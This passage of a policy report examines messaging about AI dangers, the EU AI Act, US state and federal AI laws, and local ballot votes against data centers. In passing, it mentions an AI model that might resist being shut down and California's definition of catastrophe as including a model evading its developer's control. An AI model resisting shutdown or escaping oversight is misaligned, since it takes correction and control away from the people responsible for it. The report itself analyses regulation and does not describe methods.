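Trippenbach and colleagues, most of whom work for campaign organizations, want to raise that share. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, to find out which messages about AI's dangers would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

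Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about extinction came last. But extinction came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, so the claim in the article's summary that it did worst in every demographic group is exaggerated.

The method makes people choose between messages, so they can't rate everything as very worrying. But it measures only how messages compare with one another, not how many people any of them would persuade to act. Nobody in the study signed a petition. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but seldom connected their own job worries with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Poor writing could also explain some of the results, since each theme had only three messages. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered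 the average for mental health.

The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and respond more to dangers they can connect with their own lives, but they acknowledge that they haven't tested these explanations for AI. Coxon's warning spread widely eleven months later, which shows that a message about extinction can reach a large audience. It may have worked because an insider had given up his job over it, so a slogan would not have the same effect.

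Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should use everyday worries to build support for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. Their model is the environmental movement, which grouped air quality, biodiversity and energy under one name. Anger about chatbots that harm teenagers, for example, could lead lawmakers to require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. Once an agency had the power to inspect models, it could look for more dangerous behavior too.

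This plan uses lumping on purpose. It is close to what Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurship, in which activists or companies try to start a cascade that advances their aims. Kuran and Sunstein say such campaigns can help society, so the resemblance isn't a reason to reject the plan. The plan is honest if campaigners tell people what the rules are for. It would be much harder to defend if parents signed a petition about chatbots and children without learning that its organizers mainly wanted to prevent human extinction.

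Whether the plan would work depends on how far the remedies for different risks overlap. Whistleblower protection would help with almost any danger that a company knows about. Safety tests overlap less, because testing how a chatbot talks to a lonely teenager won't reveal whether it would resist being shut down. Liability is probably the weakest part of the plan, because it makes companies pay for the damage they cause, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. The researchers also warn that lawmakers might stop at age limits or symbolic bans.

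### Three tests of distortion

A government's priorities are distorted if its effort is badly out of line with expected harm. Comparing budgets with total harm would repeat the EPA task force's mistake, so the better comparison is between what a rule costs and the harm it would prevent. For a danger whose likelihood is unknown, one can calculate how likely it would have to be for the rule to be worthwhile:

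break-even chance per year = yearly cost of the rule / (share of the risk it removes × damage)

Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and would halve the chance of an AI disaster that would do $2 trillion of damage. The rule is worthwhile if the yearly chance of the disaster without it is above 0.1%, so someone who puts the chance at 1% should support the rule and someone who puts it at 0.01% should oppose it. When informed people disagree that much, this cost-benefit test can't show that the government is overreacting. A legislature can also give extra weight to unfair or involuntary harms, as Slovic would want, but it should say how much extra weight it gives them.

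Another sign of distortion is a rule whose scope doesn't match the risk that prompted it. When TWA flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing 230 people, many Americans suspected terrorists. The government adopted security measures that cost taxpayers an estimated $400 million a year, according to Kuran and Sunstein, although no evidence pointed to a bomb or a missile. Investigators later concluded that a fuel tank had exploded, so the measures would not have prevented the crash. A mismatched rule may still do some good, since terrorism was a real danger. One can check an AI law for this mismatch by comparing the systems it covers with the systems that could cause the harm. A law prompted by chatbots that harmed teenagers would be too broad if it covered hospital scheduling software, and too narrow if it covered only apps sold as companions.

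Priorities are also distorted when serious risks have no rule or agency to deal with them. The EPA's experts ranked indoor air pollution as a high risk to health, but the public hardly worried about it. To find such gaps in AI policy, analysts have to start from a list of harms, because existing laws cover only the risks that lawmakers have already noticed.

A policy can fail any of these tests for reasons other than public worry, such as lobbyists narrowing a bill or drafters copying an old definition. Worry is more likely to be the cause if it rose before lawmakers acted and if they based their choices on the feared example rather than the evidence. Superfund meets the first condition, since polls showed strong demand for action before Congress voted. The law covered far more than Love Canal, so whether it meets the second depends on how dangerous America's other waste sites were.

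## What AI laws separate and what they lump together

Most AI laws in late 2026 define AI broadly, but few impose the same duties on all of it. A company's duties usually depend on what its system decides, how much computing went into its model, or who uses its chatbot. Legislators can still get priorities wrong by passing rules whose burdens outweigh the harm they would prevent, regulating the wrong systems, or leaving a serious risk unregulated.

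### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That covers welfare software, chatbots and any future superintelligence, but few of the Act's duties apply to a system just because it meets the definition.

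The European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains that duties under the EU's AI law depend on risk. The law bans some practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior. High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets benefits, require risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. For a third tier, the law requires only openness. For example, a chatbot's maker must make clear to users that they are talking to a machine. The law imposes almost no duties on other uses, such as spam filters.

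Sorting systems by use works badly for a model that has no particular use. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its draft had no chapter on general-purpose models. EU governments started discussing general-purpose AI in late 2021, and ChatGPT later made the gap urgent. The European Parliament backed duties for such models in June 2023, and negotiators agreed on a separate chapter that December.

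Under that chapter, developers of general-purpose models must document them, pass information to companies that build products on them, and have a policy on copyright. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. A computer that performs a trillion operations a second would need over 300,000 years to do that many.

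Like the process-based rules for GM crops, the threshold depends on how the developer built the model, and it goes out of date. Suppose a model takes 8 × 10^25 operations to train, and developers halve the computing needed for the same abilities every year. Four years later, an equally capable model would take 0.5 × 10^25 operations and fall below the threshold. A specialized program for designing proteins could also help someone make a weapon, even if training it took far fewer than 10^25 operations. The threshold is a starting point, since the Commission can add models below it to the list and developers can argue that a model above it isn't dangerous.

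In 2026 the EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses but not those on general-purpose models. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). Rules for listed uses such as hiring and benefits, originally due in August 2026, now apply from December 2, 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from August 2, 2028. The rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* reports that developers who hoped for looser ones didn't get them.

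Officials in Europe therefore have AI Act rules to enforce against the largest models. But the EU has delayed the high-risk rules, which address the kind of harm that people already suffer, so an agency that uses AI to assess benefit claims has another year before they apply. Data protection law already covers some automated decisions, so claimants have some protection.

The European Parliament's briefing gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out only in October 2026. Critics had also complained that the rules were too heavy. Fear of superintelligence probably didn't cause the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time.

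### American laws

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. States have passed separate laws for different problems, and the federal government has acted mainly on the most advanced models and on sexual deepfakes.

Colorado's law on automated decisions covers jobs, schooling, housing, loans, insurance, health care and public benefits. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a company must tell people when software plays a real part in such a decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it and the software's role. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a review by someone with the power to overturn the result, as far as that is "commercially reasonable". The company must also provide a way to find out the software's name, version and developer. That could help a rejected applicant check whether the same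 program has failed elsewhere, although the law doesn't require the company to name any general-purpose model it is built on.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with catastrophes. SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU threshold. A single incident counts as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage, because a model helped make weapons of mass destruction, committed serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's control. The largest developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's law is similar.

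Other laws cover chatbots and fake images. California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide, and to remind children at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. The federal Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint.

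President Trump's June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it didn't allow them back until July 1. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders couldn't check which models it covered or why.

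| Measure | What it applies to | Main risk | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Listed uses, and safety parts of products | Error and bias | Due December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose chapter | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Misuse, loss of control | In force |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Software that influences important decisions | Error and bias | Due January 2027, with a lawsuit over its predecessor |
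| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations | Catastrophe | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Models above 10^26 operations | Catastrophe | Due January 2027 |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Harm to vulnerable users | In force |
| Take It Down Act | Sexual images without consent | Misuse | In force |
| June 2026 federal order | The most advanced models | National security | In operation, details undisclosed |

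It is hard to judge whether these laws are worth their cost. The US Chamber of Commerce complained that Colorado's officials had published no estimate of what their rules would cost businesses (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). For the catastrophe laws, the answer depends mostly on how large a disaster one expects. Suppose SB 53 cost developers $50 million a year and cut the risk of a disaster by 1%. If the disaster would do $1 billion of damage, the law would save at most $10 million a year, even if the disaster were certain to happen every year. If it would do $1 trillion of damage, the law would be worthwhile at any yearly risk above 0.5%. This calculation leaves out the benefit of incident reports, which would help everyone estimate the risk.

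### When a definition catches ordinary software

A broad definition of AI causes trouble when it subjects everyday programs to rules that weren't meant for them. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act defined AI using a list of techniques that included statistical methods and searching for the best solution to a problem, so a program that planned delivery routes could have qualified. Negotiators replaced the list with a definition based on whether a system infers how to produce its output, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines excluded some uses of long-established methods, such as linear regression. But a narrower definition may let a bank avoid the Act's duties by switching from machine learning to a formula.

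Colorado has tried both approaches. Its 2024 law covered "high-risk" artificial intelligence, and Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* attributes much of the concern about that law to its breadth. The 2026 law that replaced it dropped "artificial intelligence" in favor of "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that uses personal data and computation to produce output that helps someone make a decision about a person. The new law excludes 14 everyday technologies, including calculators, spell-checkers and firewalls.

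Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new definition as leaving out many systems that lack machine learning, but the text seems broader than that. A landlord's program that adds ten points for a steady job and subtracts twenty for a missed rent payment would probably count, because it uses personal data and computation to produce a score, even though few people would call it AI. This makes sense, because a tenant rejected by simple arithmetic needs an explanation as much as one rejected by AI. The law does exempt spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning, so a landlord who works out the same scores in a spreadsheet and reviews them by hand might not be covered.

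The larger gaps in Colorado's law involve tools that seem harmless. The law excludes tools that only summarize information for human review of administrative processing. Canada's immigration department put the software that invented a woman's job duties in this category, so a similar error in a Colorado benefits office might fall outside the law. The law also excludes some technology for preventing fraud. Depending on how courts read it, that exclusion could apply to software that flags benefit claims as suspicious, which is close to what went wrong in Australia's robodebt program. The law fits its target well in most areas, but these exceptions may leave out two kinds of error that have already harmed people.

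Colorado's decision law mostly excludes general chatbots, provided their makers don't market them for such decisions and have a policy against that use. The state passed a separate law on chatbots the same year. The two laws separate very different risks, but neither may clearly cover a manager who ignores the policy and asks a chatbot to rank job applicants.

### Which risks get laws

Counting laws by subject gives a rough idea of what legislators care about. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, five American states had laws on deepfakes in elections before 2024, and fifteen more adopted such measures that year. The new measures made up over a tenth of the 131 AI-related laws that states passed in 2024.

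The number of laws about an AI problem may not show how serious legislators think it is. If fifteen states copy one short bill, that counts as fifteen laws, while a long law on hiring, loans and benefits counts as one. Some problems are also easier to legislate about, such as deepfakes, which have obvious victims and which few companies want to defend.

A survey of 1,320 Americans allows a comparison between the public's worries and these laws. In June and July 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked them whether AI would have a positive or negative effect in 13 areas. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that people were optimistic only about medical research. The table shows five other areas. The net figure is the share who expected a positive effect minus the share who expected a negative one.

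| Area | Net expectation | Example of a law |
|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | −63 | State privacy laws that cover some automated profiling |
| Children's safety online | −50 | California's companion chatbot law |
| Jobs | −46 | Connecticut's rule on mass-layoff notices |
| Accuracy of news and information | −39 | State laws on election deepfakes |
| Government services | −7 | Colorado's rules on public benefits |

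The clearest mismatch is over jobs, which also topped the list when campaigners tested messages about AI's dangers. Connecticut now requires employers to disclose in mass-layoff notices whether AI played a part (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The rule informs the public but gives workers no money or training. However, unemployment insurance and retraining programs can help displaced workers without mentioning AI, so a count of AI laws understates what governments do about jobs.

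Privacy is the public's greatest worry of the 13, but bills to protect it often fail. In 2026 Colorado's legislature considered three bills that would have restricted police access to data that could identify people. It postponed all three indefinitely, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The catastrophe laws are mismatched in the other direction. Superintelligence came 13th out of 16 in Clearer Thinking's survey of concerns, yet two large states have laws about models that could escape control. Many people say they are concerned about human survival, so the laws aren't unpopular. But experts and advocacy groups probably did more than voters to get them passed, as one would expect when an issue is a low priority for voters.

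The laws on fake images and chatbots match recorded incidents fairly well. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024. Among these, the AI Index highlights fake intimate images and a chatbot linked to a teenager's suicide. Parents who blamed chatbots for their children's deaths campaigned for California's law on companion chatbots. Their campaign resembled an availability cascade, but it led to a law that fits the danger. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it can meet a person's social needs, so it could apply to a general chatbot that a lonely teenager confides in.

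Incident databases rely heavily on news reports, so they are a poor guide to errors that nobody notices. Legislators who used incident counts to set priorities would underrate the risks of the decisions covered by Colorado's law and Europe's delayed rules.

### The votes against data centers

On November 3, 2026, local voters in ten American states decided 41 ballot measures on data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI and other online services. The count is CNBC's, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against data centers in all but one case. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

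The measures differed a lot. Four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five banned them outright. Some questions in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory. A Wisconsin measure requires voter approval for any development costing over $450 million, which could include a factory or a hospital. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments in general, so the result may reflect a dislike of red tape rather than support for data centers.

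Whether these votes were a poor fit depends on what voters wanted to prevent. A town that bans data centers avoids their noise, their traffic and their use of local land and water. But it may not avoid higher electricity bills. TechSpot reports that in the region run by PJM, a grid operator whose territory includes Ohio, companies have often spread the cost of grid upgrades across all customers, so residents could help pay for upgrades that serve a data center in the next county. The ban would do even less about AI itself, since residents could still lose benefits because of faulty software or receive a call from a cloned voice. Only a large number of bans could slow AI development, by making computing scarcer or more expensive.

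### Power bills or unease about AI?

Most opponents of AI data centers give local reasons. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71% of Americans opposed a local data center in a March Gallup survey, compared with 53% who opposed a local nuclear power plant. In April, Gallup asked opponents to explain their view in their own words. Half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, about one in five mentioned quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining answers were concerns about AI. Open-ended answers reflect what comes to mind first, though, and someone who dislikes AI may cite water because it is easier to defend as a reason.

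The Annenberg survey is better evidence that something other than fear of AI was changing. Opposition to local data centers rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July, while the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country barely changed, going from 42% to 39%. Steady unease can't by itself explain a 12-point rise. The warnings of September 2026 came after the rise, so they can't have started it. But people could have been uneasy about AI all along and only started to connect it with data centers that spring, perhaps because of local campaigns.

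People who use AI a lot also oppose data centers almost as much as people who don't use it. In the Annenberg survey, 54% of nonusers and 29% of heavy users expected AI to harm the country, a gap of 25 points. If that attitude drove opposition to data centers, nonusers should have been much more opposed, but the figures were 64% and 60%. As a rough estimate, the extra opposition that comes from a negative view of AI is:

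gap in opposition / gap in negative views = 4 / 25 = 0.16, or 16 percentage points

With 39% of Americans holding a negative view of AI, this would account for about 6 of the 61 points of opposition. The estimate is very uncertain because, given the size of the groups, the true gap in opposition could be between −3 and 11 points. At 11 points, a negative view of AI would account for about 17 of the 61. Heavy users also tend to be young, and people under 30 were the most opposed to data centers, which could hide some of the effect of AI attitudes.

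In a survey of more than 3,200 Americans, the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) found that the median person who didn't support a local data center would change their mind for a $10,000 tax rebate. That suggests many people were weighing costs and would accept compensation. However, 22% of those who didn't support one wanted more than $1 million, and the offer was hypothetical. About four in five people on both sides said that all five factors on the researchers' list, including AI development, had influenced them. This is only weak evidence that each factor mattered, because people can easily agree with everything on a list.

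Researchers who think AI itself matters more can point to surveys that ask about it directly. RCPmag's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026) describes a Milltown Partners survey of 6,872 registered voters that linked much of the opposition to unease about AI, the power of technology companies and who will share the gains. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters in which 57% opposed a data center without AI rules and 38% opposed one with safety rules attached. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so it has an interest in the result. Any attractive condition might lower opposition, and the poll would be more persuasive if it had compared safety rules with another condition, such as a promise of lower electricity bills.

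*The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that physical effects can't be the main cause of opposition to data centers because Americans would sooner accept a coal plant nearby, even though coal smoke kills people. This assumes that people judge a coal plant by its death toll, but Germany's nuclear phase-out suggests that they often don't. People may also prefer a coal plant because it produces electricity, which a data center only uses. The blogger Andy Masley argues that opponents are responding to concrete local harms, but warns that this conclusion would be convenient for him.

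A Harvard poll of 1,000 Americans in November 2025 measured support for data centers and other big projects on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centers scored 0.51, car factories 0.57 and petrochemical plants 0.37, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the poll, concluded that people judge data centers much as they judge other industrial projects. This finding may no longer hold, because the poll took place a year before the votes and opinion has since turned sharply against data centers.

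Money and fairness also played a part. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that several Democrats who won statewide races in Texas campaigned on data centers. One of them, Senator-elect James Talarico, wants to end a sales tax exemption projected to cost the state $3.3 billion. A voter can resent that subsidy without worrying about water or AI.

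Local costs seem to have driven most of the opposition, and unease about AI probably added to it. An experiment could separate the two by describing the same building to different groups as a center for training AI, storing bank records or streaming video, and promising half of each group that their electricity bills wouldn't rise. If people objected much more to the AI version, that would suggest the building's purpose matters. The election results are less useful because almost every measure went the same way, so researchers would need to compare the size of each majority with local bills, water supplies and attitudes to AI.

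### One law or many

The best argument for a broad statute is that companies can find new uses for general-purpose models faster than legislatures can act. One company may use the same model to answer customers, rank job applicants and summarize insurance claims. If each use has its own law, a new use may not be covered by any of them, and three regulators may investigate the same fault without sharing what they find. The EU's law avoids some of these problems. It requires model developers to give information to the companies that build on their models, so the maker of a hiring tool has a right to know about the model's limitations. The Commission can also add new uses to the high-risk list without legislators rewriting the law.

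Separate laws have advantages too. A medical regulator knows what a dangerous scan result looks like, and a labor department knows how employers hire. The EU itself moved in this direction in 2026, when it left AI in machinery to the existing rules on machine safety. A legislature can also fix one law without reopening the others. In Colorado, a federal court order in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI put enforcement of the decision law and any replacement on hold, but didn't mention the chatbot law.

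The history of GM crops suggests that a broad statute becomes hard to change once it combines many different rules. The AI Act has done better so far, since the EU delayed one part while keeping the rules for general-purpose models in place. A workable compromise is to use a broad definition of AI only for a regulator's power to investigate, and to set narrow duties for each kind of harm. Investigations could then find uses that the duties miss, such as the summarizing tools that Colorado excluded.

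### Public opinion, lobbying and jurisdiction

Voters' worries best explain the laws on children and fake images. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the EU's 2026 amendments, which mostly eased the rules, also banned apps that make fake nude images of people. Few companies would campaign to keep such apps legal, and the victims are easy to picture.

Public opinion can't explain why the rules on automated decisions got weaker. In the Annenberg survey, 68% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said too much. Yet Colorado dropped its requirements for risk management and impact assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine attributes the change to extensive industry pushback and xAI's lawsuit. But Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the 2024 law when he signed it, and both houses passed the replacement by large majorities, so some legislators may also have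 found the old law unworkable.

Industry pressure also affected California's approach to AI catastrophes. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which many AI companies opposed. He objected that it sorted models by size and ignored whether they were used in risky settings, which is an argument against lumping different risks together. But SB 53, a less strict bill he signed a year later, also sorts models by size. The main difference is that SB 53 requires developers to be transparent and report incidents instead of holding them to a general standard of care.

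Jurisdiction explains much of the rest. The EU has long regulated the safety of products sold across its borders, and the AI Act borrows that system of standards and conformity checks. American states regulate insurance and consumer protection, so they write laws about decisions and chatbots. Towns control land use but have no say over how OpenAI trains a model. For a voter worried about AI in general, a vote on a data center may be the only chance to act on that worry, even if it's a poor fit.

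Conflict between Washington and the states also affects which laws survive. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws, but his plan for a national standard exempted laws on child safety and most rules on data centers. A July 2026 federal proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, although the state had already repealed it (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). State legislators therefore have a better chance of keeping a chatbot law than a law on biased lending, whichever problem does more harm.
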